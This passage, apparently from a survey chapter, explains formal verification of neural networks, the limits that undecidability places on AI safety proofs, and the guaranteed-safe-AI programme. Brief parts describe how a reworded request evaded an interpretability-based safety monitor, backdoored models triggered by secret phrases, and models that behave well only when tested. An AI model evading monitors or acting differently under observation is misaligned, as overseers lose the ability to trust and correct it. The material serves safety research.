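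y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1.

Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 3. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, tracks the range of each quantity. Both sums lie between −2 and 2, so each unit outputs between 0 and 2, and y is at most 4, which is correct but too weak to prove the claim. The first unit reaches 2 only if x₂ is 1, and the second only if x₂ is −1, but interval arithmetic does not account for both units using the same x₂.

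We can do better by treating each unit as either on (its sum is positive) or off. In each case the network reduces to a simple formula:

| First unit | Second unit | y | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 2x₁ | 2 |
| On | Off | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| Off | On | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| Off | Off | 0 | 0 |

So y is at most 2, which is a stronger bound than we needed. But two units required four cases, and n undecided units can require 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

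A proof about a smaller region of inputs often involves fewer cases. If x₁ is between 0.5 and 1 and x₂ is between −0.2 and 0.2, both sums are always positive, so both units are on and y = 2x₁. For this reason, it is usually easier to prove something about the inputs near a given one than about every input a network might receive.

### Reluplex

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. This is because a network can encode a logic puzzle. Suppose a, b and c are each 0 or 1, and one condition of the puzzle is "a or b or not c". The unit ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 if the inputs violate this condition (c is 1 and the others are 0) and 0 otherwise. If a network adds up one such unit for each condition, its output is 0 exactly when the inputs solve the puzzle. (Extra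 units can rule out inputs between 0 and 1.) A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output can reach 0 could also decide quickly whether any such puzzle has a solution.

Verifying a network can take less work than the worst case. Reluplex extends the simplex method to networks of ReLUs. It represents each unit's input and output as separate variables and at first lets them violate the ReLU rule. It then repairs the violations one by one. It splits a unit into "on" and "off" cases only when it has to, and many units never need splitting.

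Earlier specialised tools could handle only very small networks, for example one hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Katz and colleagues verified properties of 45 networks with 300 units each, from a prototype of ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft. Among other properties, they proved that a network always reports "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away. These networks have only five inputs, so a theorem can cover a wide range of real encounters. But the theorem covers only the network's advice, not whether that advice keeps the aircraft apart, which also depends on how they move.

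### Sloping bounds

Modern verifiers get much further before they have to split anything. For z between −2 and 2, the graph of ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 2)/2, which joins its two ends. Using this line for both units in the small network gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

This proves the original claim without splitting into cases. It improves on interval arithmetic by keeping x₁ and x₂ in the formula, so that x₂ can cancel. We would still have to split to prove that y is at most 2.5.

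The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, works this way through a whole network, layer by layer. It adjusts the slope of the line below each ReLU (the α in its name) to get the tightest final bound. If the bound is still too weak, it splits an undecided unit into two cases and uses the extra condition in each case to recalculate the bound (the β). It drops a case once the bound proves the property there, and continues splitting the others. Graphics processors let it work on many cases at once.

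### The 2026 competition

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 queries (94%) in the main track of the 2026 competition for these tools, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 without a recorded error. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck over two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

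The overall percentage depends heavily on which queries the participants chose. Almost a third of them came from one set of tiny sentence classifiers. The results for individual sets are more informative:

| Network | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Image classifier VGGNet-16 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
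| Image classifiers for 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

(The results are those of α,β-CROWN.)

The ACAS Xu row shows how much the methods have improved. Some of these queries originally took days or never finished, but three tools now settle all 186 within a time limit of about two minutes per query.

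A network's size alone doesn't reliably predict how hard it is to verify. VGGNet-16 is the largest network in the competition, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, some of which allow changes to just one pixel. A small change leaves most units clearly on or off, which makes proofs easier. The vision transformers are roughly 2,000 times smaller, but more than a third of the queries about them remained unresolved.

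The sentence classifiers are the most relevant to people's concerns about chatbots. One dataset is for recognising when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. In this benchmark, a language model turns generated variants of each sentence into lists of numbers, and a verifier checks whether a small classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the smallest box containing those lists. In 662 of the 1,080 boxes the classifier gives a wrong answer at some point, although that point may not correspond to any real sentence. Even when the classifier is proved correct throughout a box, a new paraphrase may fall outside it. The proof also does not cover the language model that produced the numbers.

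### Trusting the verdict

A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but there is usually nothing comparable to check when a verifier reports that a property holds. Verifiers are large programs without the small kernel that makes Lean's proofs trustworthy, and they do make errors. The competition recorded 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and one from the winner.

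To catch errors, the competition includes queries with known answers, such as 100 networks that encode logic puzzles. A deliberately simple tool, SuperSimple, got 14 of these wrong. The organisers hope to require proofs that a separate program can check, which Ladner and colleagues describe as a longer-term goal.

Most verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but the computer running the network rounds after every operation. If the exact output is barely inside the safe set, the computed output may be outside it. The organisers specified which software is used to check counterexamples, so borderline results are reproducible but still depend on that software.

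### Transformers and language models

Language models are transformers, which are harder to verify than ReLU networks. The attention step computes how much each part of the text should influence the others. It multiplies quantities that both depend on the input and then applies exponentials, and straight lines fit the results poorly.

The vision transformers in the competition have only two or three layers, because the α,β-CROWN team made them shallow and narrow to keep verification feasible. The team also removed queries with counterexamples that an attack could find. Another tool, ACT, reported that all 200 properties hold, but a tool that always answered "safe" would probably have got the same score. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other queries.

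Memory also limits these methods, because standard versions have to fit the weights and the bounds on a single graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, adapted techniques used to train large models so that the work could be spread over several processors. This allows larger networks to fit in memory, but it doesn't tighten loose bounds.

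Researchers have begun to prove properties of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied its smallest version, which has 124 million parameters. Earlier work had identified two attention heads, the components that carry out the attention step, in the first layer that attend to an earlier occurrence of the same word. Zhang and colleagues tested whether each head would keep its main target if the numbers representing the text changed slightly. For the smallest changes, they proved this on all 60 test sentences for one head but on only one sentence for the other. This result is useful because the two heads had seemed to do the same job.

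The changes were extremely small, however. Even the larger ones were only about 3–7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so the proof doesn't cover replacing a single word. For the full depth of the model, the team also estimated one error term from samples and doubled it for safety. They found no counterexamples, but a sampled estimate is only evidence, so the full-depth result isn't strictly proved.

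Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, examined the simpler networks that people train to imitate part of a model so that they can interpret its internal activity. The active units in these networks have labels that people can understand. In one example, a request about cultivating a pathogen activated units labelled as relating to pathogens. After a slight rewording, the main active units related to workplace culture, so a safety monitor that relied on them would have let the request through.

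Ladner and Althoff used verifiers to bound the difference between the stand-in and the model at each layer of GPT-2. Retraining one stand-in for this purpose cut the proved maximum difference by about 90%, but they could guarantee for only two or three of its 20 strongest features that the feature would survive the rewordings. This may be partly due to GPT-2 itself, since its predicted next word changed for 21% of the mildest rewordings.

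No verifier can yet handle all of GPT-2 in this way, so Ladner and Althoff propose verifying one block of layers at a time. If every possible output of each block lies in the region where the next block has been verified, the results combine into a theorem about the whole model. At one layer in the middle of GPT-2, the regions they could verify were about five times too small to meet this condition.

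Today's largest open models have thousands of times as many parameters as the smallest GPT-2. Even a verifier that could handle them would not provide the kind of theorem people want, because nearly all these queries concern the neighbourhood of one input, and any input outside it needs a new proof. An agent may read millions of documents that resemble none of the inputs anyone has checked.

### Compact proofs

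One way to prove something about all inputs is to use an understanding of how the network works. People prove that a sorting program is correct by reasoning about its algorithm rather than examining every possible list. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover the algorithm that a trained network has learned, and Gross, Agrawal and colleagues turned such explanations into proofs in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024).

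They trained 151 one-layer transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Their theorems have the form

average score of the model over all inputs ≥ b,

where the score here is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so b is a lower bound on accuracy. Each proof has two parts. The first is a program that calculates b from the weights. The second is a mathematical argument that, for any weights whatever, the number it calculates never exceeds the true accuracy. The team measured the length of a proof roughly by the amount of arithmetic in the calculation.

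The longest proof runs the model on all 16.8 million possible inputs. The shorter ones use what the team learned about how the model works. The model gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, then copies the number that gets the most. The order of the numbers hardly matters. The shorter proofs therefore check only sequences containing at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other) and allow for the worst possible order. Even shorter proofs replace parts of the model with simpler approximations and allow for the error.

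| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Sequences of at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Fewer combinations, using more of the mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with two parts of the model simplified | 2 million | 61.0% |

The second proof takes about four million times less arithmetic than the first, yet its bound is less than five percentage points weaker. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs needed more understanding of the mechanism, and that more faithful explanations gave better bounds. A plausible explanation that leaves out something important will therefore produce a poor bound, which makes proofs a good test of explanations. *Evaluating Explanations*, a 2025 paper on how to judge claims about a network's mechanisms, discusses compact proofs for this reason.

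The main obstacle, visible in the drop from 95% to 61%, is that the models' weights contain small irregularities that the explanation doesn't cover. The resulting errors mostly cancel in practice, and the models are right 99.9% of the time, but a proof has to assume that the errors all push in the worst direction unless somebody can show otherwise. If 100 errors of size 1 have random signs, their sum is typically about 10, but a proof with no information about the signs has to allow for 100. When Gross and colleagues used a cruder method to bound the errors, the accuracy they could prove fell to about 0.0003%.

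This happened in a model with one layer. In a deep model, each layer can amplify the errors from the previous layer. If the worst-case error doubled at every layer, it would grow a billionfold in 30 layers.

Avoiding this would require explaining nearly everything the network does, a goal that has become less popular. In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team moved its focus to safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. Jack Lindsey wrote in the team's *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult. Work on tools that translate internal activity into text is progressing better, and these tools already support some of Anthropic's monitors, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Partial explanations can be very useful for monitoring, but a proof also has to allow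 for everything they leave out.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) proposes a more modest approach, which is to extract the part of a transformer that handles one narrow task and have a solver check claims about it on a finite set of inputs. This avoids explaining the whole model, but the guarantee covers only that task and those inputs.

### Heuristic arguments

A proof has to hold in the worst case for whatever it doesn't explain. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), working at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, suggested a weaker standard, under which an argument can treat two quantities as unrelated until somebody points out a connection.

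If x₁ and x₂ in the earlier two-unit network are random numbers between −1 and 1, each unit's output exceeds 1 with probability 1/8. If we presume that the units are independent, we estimate that both outputs exceed 1 with probability 1/64. But when both units are on, their outputs add up to 2x₁, which is at most 2. Taking this into account lowers the estimate to zero, because the outputs can't both exceed 1.

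A sound proof could not have its conclusion overturned like this, but a heuristic argument can give a sensible estimate when a proof would be impossibly long or give a useless bound. It would treat the 100 random errors as mostly cancelling out. Unlike testing, it works from the structure of the network and could in principle detect a failure too rare to appear in any sample.

This style of reasoning is hard to turn into a precise method. Christiano and colleagues wanted an estimator that takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. They left open whether such an estimator can accept the arguments that mathematicians find reasonable without accepting spurious ones. For example, somebody shouldn't be able to make a dangerous system look safe by mentioning only the connections that lower an estimate of risk.

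Progress on language models has been limited. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outcomes in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared ways of estimating how often small transformers produce a very unlikely token. Searching for inputs that lead to the token worked better than extrapolating from the model's internal activity, though both beat plain sampling. Extrapolation is more like a heuristic argument than search is, so the result was mildly discouraging for heuristic arguments.

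Even a good estimator would have trouble with deliberate sabotage. Suppose a model misbehaves only when two features are active together, and each is active once in a million inputs. If they are independent, both are active once in a trillion inputs. But an attacker who trained the model to respond to a secret phrase could have made that phrase activate both. Unless the estimator accounts for this connection, it will be wrong about the sabotaged model, which is the case that matters most.

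### Why "does not deceive" is not a query

Even if a verifier could handle the largest language model and every possible input, somebody would still have to specify the safe set S before it could be used against deception. Nobody has written "does not deceive" as a condition on a network's inputs and outputs. The output "all the tests passed" can't simply be put in S or left out, because it is true on some occasions and false on others. Even a false report isn't necessarily deceptive, since the model may have misread the results. Deception depends on what the model took to be true and what it was trying to make the reader believe, and neither appears in the output.

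A condition on the network's internal activity looks more promising. If a feature meant "the tests failed", we could try to prove that the model never reports success while that feature is active. A verifier could work with this condition, but the theorem would be about a pattern of numbers, and it would concern deception only if the feature was active whenever the model had registered a failure. The pathogen and workplace example shows how easily a label can stop matching what a model is processing. The model might also represent the failure in another way that nobody has labelled.

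A rule that a language model must never print a particular password is easy to state and can be enforced without any theorem about the network. An ordinary program can search each reply for the password and block it, as the spending checker blocks payments. A proof is more useful when no single output is wrong by itself. For example, a model that screens job applications should give the same answer when only the applicant's name changes. An outside program would have to run the model again for every name, while a proof could cover all the names at once.

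## Do undecidability and incompleteness rule out proofs about general-purpose systems?

Proofs about large networks fail mostly because the calculations are too long. Some researchers argue that there is also a limit that faster computers couldn't remove. They rely on theorems by Kurt Gödel, Alan Turing and Henry Rice about what algorithms and proof systems can't do. The theorems are correct, but they rule out less than people often think.

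### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to decide, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Turing showed that no algorithm solves it. Suppose a program D always gave the right answer. Somebody could then write a program G that runs D on G's own code, then loops forever if D predicts that G will stop and stops if D predicts that it won't. D would be wrong about G, so D can't exist.

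Rice's theorem (1953) extends this to nearly everything people want to know about programs. It concerns properties of what a program computes, not how its text is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property. For example, an algorithm can decide whether a program has fewer than 100 lines, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it ever prints a password.

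Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, applied this reasoning to AI. Take any program P, and build an agent that first runs P in isolation and then takes a forbidden action. The agent reaches the forbidden action only if P stops, so

the agent is safe ⇔ P never halts.

An algorithm that judged every agent correctly would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

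*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that checks the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program counts as safe if it never opens the safe, so it is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open problem in November 2026. Pérez-Acle ran the program for a million steps and the safe stayed shut. A similar program, which tests the false claim that every square is below one million, opened the safe at step 1,001. A run can also prove a program safe, if the program stops or returns to an exact earlier state without opening the safe. But if Goldbach's conjecture is true, the program that tests it never stops or repeats a state, so no finite run can prove it safe.

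### What the theorem leaves open

Rice's theorem is about algorithms that must give the right answer for all programs. A particular program may still have a short safety proof, and researchers have verified individual systems such as seL4.

A checker can also abstain when it can't tell whether a program is safe. For example, a checker that approves only programs with no instruction for the forbidden action will never approve an unsafe program, though it will fail to approve some safe ones. Pérez-Acle tried cautious methods like this on all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a small language. The methods determined whether the program was safe in 98.2% of cases and were never wrong. This suggests that hard cases are rare unless somebody constructs them, although short programs are a poor guide to what an adversary would write.

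Another way around the theorem is to check actions as they happen. The agent that runs P can be placed behind a checker that has been proved to block the forbidden action. It may be impossible to tell whether the agent will ever attempt the action, but any attempt will fail, just as the spending limit holds for any agent.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) identifies which rules a checker can enforce without ever blocking a compliant agent, assuming the checker has correct information. For such a rule, every violation must happen at a definite moment, and the checker must be able to recognise from the record so far that the next action would be a violation. A daily cap on transfers and "send nothing after the user revokes access" both meet these conditions, but "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" does not. If the checker allows a payment, the confirmation may never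 come, and if it blocks the payment, it may have stopped an agent that was about to confirm.

Alfonseca and colleagues set a stricter standard for containment, requiring a control strategy that stops a machine whenever it would harm people and lets it run otherwise. A cautious checker would fail this standard because it would sometimes stop a harmless machine, which makes the machine less useful but no more dangerous. They also doubt that restricting the class of programs could help, because a superintelligence would need a fully general programming language and would take the state of the world as its input. This is a good argument against restricting what the machine computes, but it is much weaker against restricting what the machine can do with the results.

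### Designing systems so that proofs are possible

Steve Omohundro, a leading advocate of provably safe AI, responds to the halting problem by arguing that nobody needs to verify arbitrary software, because engineers can design systems whose safety can be verified. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), he and Max Tegmark add that people would need to understand only the specification and the proof checker, not the AI's proofs.

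This is a good reply for ordinary software, and engineers already work this way. The Linux kernel runs small extension programs, written in a format called eBPF, only if a verifier can establish that they are safe. If a safe program fails the check, the programmer has to rewrite it in a form that passes. The blockchain Ethereum gives every transaction a computation budget, so no transaction can run forever.

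The reply applies less clearly to trained networks, whose weights nobody designed line by line. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) shows how far it extends to them. An ordinary feed-forward network performs a fixed number of operations and then stops, so the halting problem doesn't arise. If its input has L bits, all 2ᴸ inputs could in principle be tested. Undecidability can return if the network runs in a loop, as in an agent that continues until the network outputs a stop signal, but limiting the number of rounds removes it.

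Melo and colleagues also describe a filter that replaces any output a judging program rejects with one the program accepts. The judging program therefore accepts every output of the filtered system, whatever the network's weights, provided that the network and the judging program always finish running. So designers can make the loop, the filter and the tools provable without changing the network.

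But the reply doesn't help much with claims about the network itself, such as the claim that its answers are correct. Ordinary training rewards good performance but doesn't favour weights that have short proofs. Engineers can train a certificate together with a small controller that has few inputs and a precise specification, but designing a large language model for provability is still a research aim.

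### Systems that rewrite themselves

If an AI modifies its own code, a proof about its current version may not hold for later ones. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) considers modification procedures that turn some safe programs into unsafe ones. It proves that for such a procedure, under some technical conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next modification will preserve its safety status. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping that status.

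Some systems whose behaviour keeps changing can have a lasting certificate, so Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have one doesn't follow from the theorem. Suppose a program is safe if it answers every numbered question with 0 or 1. Each modification swaps 0 and 1 in every answer except the answer to question 0, which stays the same if it is 0 and becomes 2 if it is 1. This procedure makes some safe programs unsafe, as the theorem requires. But a short induction proves that a program that starts by answering 0 to every question will change at every step and remain safe forever. The theorem rules out a method that works for every self-modifying program, but it allows proofs about many of them.

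### What incompleteness costs

Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent proof system with mechanically checkable proofs and enough arithmetic cannot prove some true statements. An agent that acts only when it can prove an action is safe may therefore refuse some safe actions, which makes it less useful. It will not take an unsafe action as long as the proof system is sound.

Pérez-Acle shows how to build a safe program that a given set of sound rules can't certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety under those rules and takes an unsafe action if it finds one. If a certificate existed, the rules would have certified an unsafe program. Since the rules are sound, no certificate exists, so the program searches forever and never takes the unsafe action. Adding a special rule to certify this program doesn't remove the limit, because the same construction produces another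 safe program that the extended rules can't certify.

Nobody needs a program like that, so refusing it loses nothing. Some useful actions may be safe without being provably safe, but nobody has shown that this is common. An agent will probably refuse much more often because it can't find a proof in time than because no proof exists. Refusal is harmless only where doing nothing is safe. A car or an aircraft needs a fallback action already proved safe.

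### A theorem about safety, trust and general intelligence

*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that no AI system can be safe, trusted and generally intelligent at once. The result depends heavily on the paper's definitions, in which a system receives a problem and either answers it or abstains.

- **Safe:** the system never gives a wrong answer.
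- **Trusted:** people assume that the system is safe.
- **AGI:** whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving it too.

Let A be a system that judges whether programs always stop. In the simplest version of the proof, A is deterministic and always finishes. We can then write a program that runs A on the program's own code. If A answers "it stops", the program loops forever. Otherwise, the program stops at once.

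If A answered "it stops", the answer would be wrong. A is safe, so it doesn't give that answer, and the program stops. Anyone who trusts A can use this argument as a short proof that the program stops. A can never give that answer itself, so it fails the definition of AGI.

The argument is valid, and Panigrahy and Sharan extend it to systems that act randomly and to planning problems. They also relax the definition of safety to let the system's stated probabilities be off by up to 0.25. For any such system that always finishes, there is a program that provably stops with probability at least 0.99 but on which the system always abstains.

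These definitions do not closely match what most people worry about. "Safe" here means never making a false claim, so an agent that deleted every backup without saying anything false would count as safe, while an assistant that got one date wrong would not. The definition of AGI is also so strict that people fail it. Suppose Alice never makes a false claim and her colleagues accept this. Somebody writes a program that loops forever if Alice says it will stop, and stops otherwise. Her colleagues can prove that it stops, but Alice can't say so without making it false. She therefore fails the definition, though few people would conclude that she lacks general intelligence.

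Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that the theorem concerns the worst case, that such systems could still solve a vast number of interesting problems, and that practical deployments may use looser definitions. A system that abstained only on puzzles about itself would be good enough for almost any purpose.

### Löb's obstacle

Alice's colleagues can assume that she never errs, but she runs into trouble if she assumes it herself. An AI trying to build a more capable successor faces a similar difficulty.

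Suppose an agent acts only when a proof system T proves the action safe, and the successor would follow the same rule. The agent can't foresee every action the successor will choose, so it needs a general guarantee that whatever T proves safe really is safe. A theorem published by Martin Löb in 1955 stands in the way. For any statement φ, and any T with enough arithmetic:

if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then T proves φ.

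The proof uses a sentence S that is equivalent to "if T proves S, then φ". (Gödel's methods show how to write such a sentence.)

1. If T proves S, then T also proves that it proves S, and together these give φ. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so T proves "if T proves S, then T proves φ".
2. By assumption, T proves "if T proves φ, then φ". Combining the two, T proves "if T proves S, then φ", which is equivalent to S.
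3. So T proves S. It then proves that it proves S, and hence proves φ.

By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove in T that "if T proves action b is safe, then b is safe" only if T already proves that b is safe. To approve the successor, the agent would therefore have to prove the safety of every action the successor might take, which defeats the purpose of building something more capable. If T proved the same kind of guarantee for every statement, it would prove it for "0 = 1", and by Löb's theorem T would then prove that 0 = 1.

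*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) describes this problem for agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which do the same in turn. Researchers have since suggested several ways around it.

An agent that uses a stronger proof system than its successor can prove the successor's system sound. In the simplest version, each generation's system is weaker than the last, but *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) mentions two ways to construct an endless chain of agents whose systems never fall below a chosen strength. It also suggests letting the successor prove theorems but not act, for example by restricting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite.

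Another option is to change the logic. Löb's theorem depends on certain rules, such as the rule that an agent that knows something also knows that it knows it. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can reason about themselves in this way. It proposes two logics that avoid the problem.

Agents that reason with probabilities may avoid the obstacle altogether. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch conditions under which an agent that maximizes expected utility has no reason to modify itself. One condition is that the agent's way of thinking doesn't itself lead to worse outcomes for it. Another, used in one of their theorems, amounts to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable". These are early results,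 and an agent that sees no reason to change itself may still have had bad goals from the start.

For safety engineering, the most practical answer is probably to keep the proof checker outside the agent. People who already trust Lean can use it to check each of a successor's proofs as it arrives, without needing Lean to prove its own soundness. Löb's theorem limits what a theory can prove about itself, but people can still trust the theory for other reasons. This approach requires that the agent be unable to replace the checker.

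### Finite systems

Real computers have finite memory, so undecidability doesn't strictly apply to them. A deterministic program with m bits of state, running without new input, has at most 2ᵐ states. After that many steps, it has either stopped or returned to an earlier state, in which case it will repeat itself from then on. Running it for long enough would therefore show, in principle, whether it is safe. But a single kilobyte of memory allows about 10²⁴⁶⁶ states, which is far too many to run through in practice.

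A better checking method can't always avoid the work of running the program. Pérez-Acle considers checkers that must decide whether a program takes a forbidden action within a budget of T steps. A program can be written to run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker answers well before the T steps are up, the program has time to do this, so a checker that is always right must sometimes do about as much work as running the program. In Pérez-Acle's tests, a checker that simulated the whole run was right about the program written against it at every budget. Seven faster checkers, including one that simulated half the run, were wrong every time.

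In the worst case, checking a program beforehand saves little or nothing over running it in a sandbox that blocks the forbidden action. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the safety of one fixed, finite system is decidable, but points out that deciding it can be infeasible, as solving chess is. A computer could in theory find perfect play by working backwards from every final position, but there are about 10⁴⁴ positions.

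These are also worst cases, and a short proof can cover an enormous number of states. The proof about the spending checker covers every sequence of requests with one step of induction. Verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete in general, yet for some networks with millions of weights, tools can prove certain properties in minutes. No one knows whether the properties people most want from a large language model have proofs of manageable length, and neither Gödel's theorem nor Rice's settles the question.

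## Can harm and the real world be described precisely enough for a proof?

A safety theorem with a short proof can still be worthless if nobody can write down what the system must avoid or how the world responds to its actions. The spending checker needed one inequality and almost no description of the world. For an agent that designs medicines, runs a power grid or talks with millions of people, somebody would have to define harm and describe how the agent could cause it. Some researchers believe this is the only reliable route to safe and powerful AI. Others doubt that anyone can do it outside a few narrow fields.

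### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed building proof requirements into all important infrastructure. They described how this would stop terrorists from using an AI to create a deadly virus, because the attackers would have to defeat three checks. A biochemical design program would release only designs proved safe for humans, computer chips would run only AI programs with a safety certificate, and DNA synthesis machines would make only sequences proved harmless.

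Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) developed a more general framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, whose seventeen authors include Tegmark, Omohundro, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They begin with the weakness of testing. Testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users got around its safeguards within a day. Somebody could train a model to have a backdoor that is extremely hard to find without knowing the trigger. A capable model might also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then.

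Even accurate statistics can go out of date. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without needing its test driver, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But other drivers may learn how cautious the car is and start driving more aggressively around it, and then the figure no longer applies.

Dalrymple and colleagues cite civil engineering as a field that moved beyond trial and error. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. They want developers of high-risk AI to be required to show that it is safe, as makers of aircraft and nuclear power stations are. The comparison with civil engineering supports developing better theory more than it supports requiring proofs. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) points out that structural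 engineers model forces and estimate tolerances, whereas guaranteed safe AI aims at much stronger formal guarantees.

The framework combines a world model and a specification with a verifier, which produces a certificate that outsiders can audit. Developers can choose how ambitious to make each part. They could use one world model, several, or several with a probability attached to each, and they have the same options for specifications.

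The strongest guarantee is a proof that the system meets the specification for every input. A proved upper limit on the probability of a violation is weaker but often more realistic. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept an estimate of such a limit if it approaches the right value as the computation runs longer. Such an estimate can be useful, but people may not know how far off it is when they stop the computation.

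### How small the risk of one action must be

Brakes fail and people do unexpected things, so proofs of zero risk are rare outside software. A more realistic target for a system, given a set W of world models that we consider possible, is:

for every world model w in W, the probability in w that the system causes harm is at most ε.

Even a small risk per action can add up, because a system acts many times. If each action causes harm with probability at most p, then n actions cause harm with probability at most n × p, whether or not the risks are independent. If p is one in a million, the limit over a million actions is 1, which guarantees nothing because no probability is higher than 1. (If each risk were exactly one in a million and independent of the others, the chance of at least one harmful action would be about 63%.) If p is one in a billion, the limit over a million actions is 0.1%.

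A popular agent would take far more than a million actions. If a million people each have an agent that makes 100 tool calls a day, the one-in-a-billion limits add up to a total risk limit of 10% after one day and 100% after ten. Keeping the total risk for a year below 0.1% would require a limit of about three in 100 trillion for each call. Testers could not confirm a rate that low, because they would need about 100 trillion tests without a failure.

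Proofs can sometimes prevent risk from adding up over many actions. If an invariant completely rules out one kind of harm, the risk of that harm is zero for each action and stays zero over any number of them. A supermartingale, a certificate that puts an upper limit on the probability of an accident, can cover a whole run of any length. But both depend on the world model being right.

### Which worlds count as possible

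Adding world models to W makes it more likely that one of them is accurate, but also makes the theorem harder to prove. If W includes a world in which an ordinary email could set off a disaster, the agent can never send email. Dalrymple and colleagues want the models to cover every effect that matters to the specification, and to overstate the danger where the details are unclear.

Attaching probabilities to the models allows a compromise. Suppose an agent wants to close a valve in a factory. The risk of an accident is one in a million if the pipes are sound and 20% if they are corroded, and engineers are 99.9% sure that they are sound. A limit that must hold in every model forbids closing the valve unless a 20% risk is acceptable. The average risk is only about 0.02%, which might be acceptable, but that figure depends almost entirely on the engineers' 99.9% estimate, which no proof can supply.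 Ammann wants the British programme's tools to work whether or not people can estimate the odds.

The real world may also differ from every model in W. If a difference that matters has probability δ, the total risk can be as high as ε + δ. Better provers can reduce ε, but reducing δ requires measurements and people who know the field.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular library for testing Python programs, regards this as the central weakness. In *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), he objects that the framework has only moved the problem "around a bit", because developers must now convince people that the world model is accurate. He would rather developers asked directly which threats worry them and why each would or wouldn't become a problem.

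He is right about where the difficulty ends up, but moving it can still be worthwhile. The same model of a car's brakes can be used with every controller anyone might train, and outsiders can test that model on a road. A general judgement that a system seems safe has to be made again for each new system. Engineers would also find out what W has to contain by thinking directly about threats, so the two approaches compete less than the talk suggests.

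### Do scientists know the rules?

Dickson's first objection is that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules from which to derive a theorem. Omohundro counters that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together cover everything in ordinary human experience, and that each branch of engineering has its own formal models. Researchers have begun to translate some of this science into Lean.

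Knowing the basic laws doesn't give anyone a model they can calculate with, though. Engineers use different approximations for optical fibres, friction and semiconductors, and they rely on experiments to choose between them. Someone who knew only particle physics and had never seen water freeze would have little hope of predicting the forms of ice that appear under high pressure. A proof would also need a limit on the error of every approximation it used, which engineers usually don't have.

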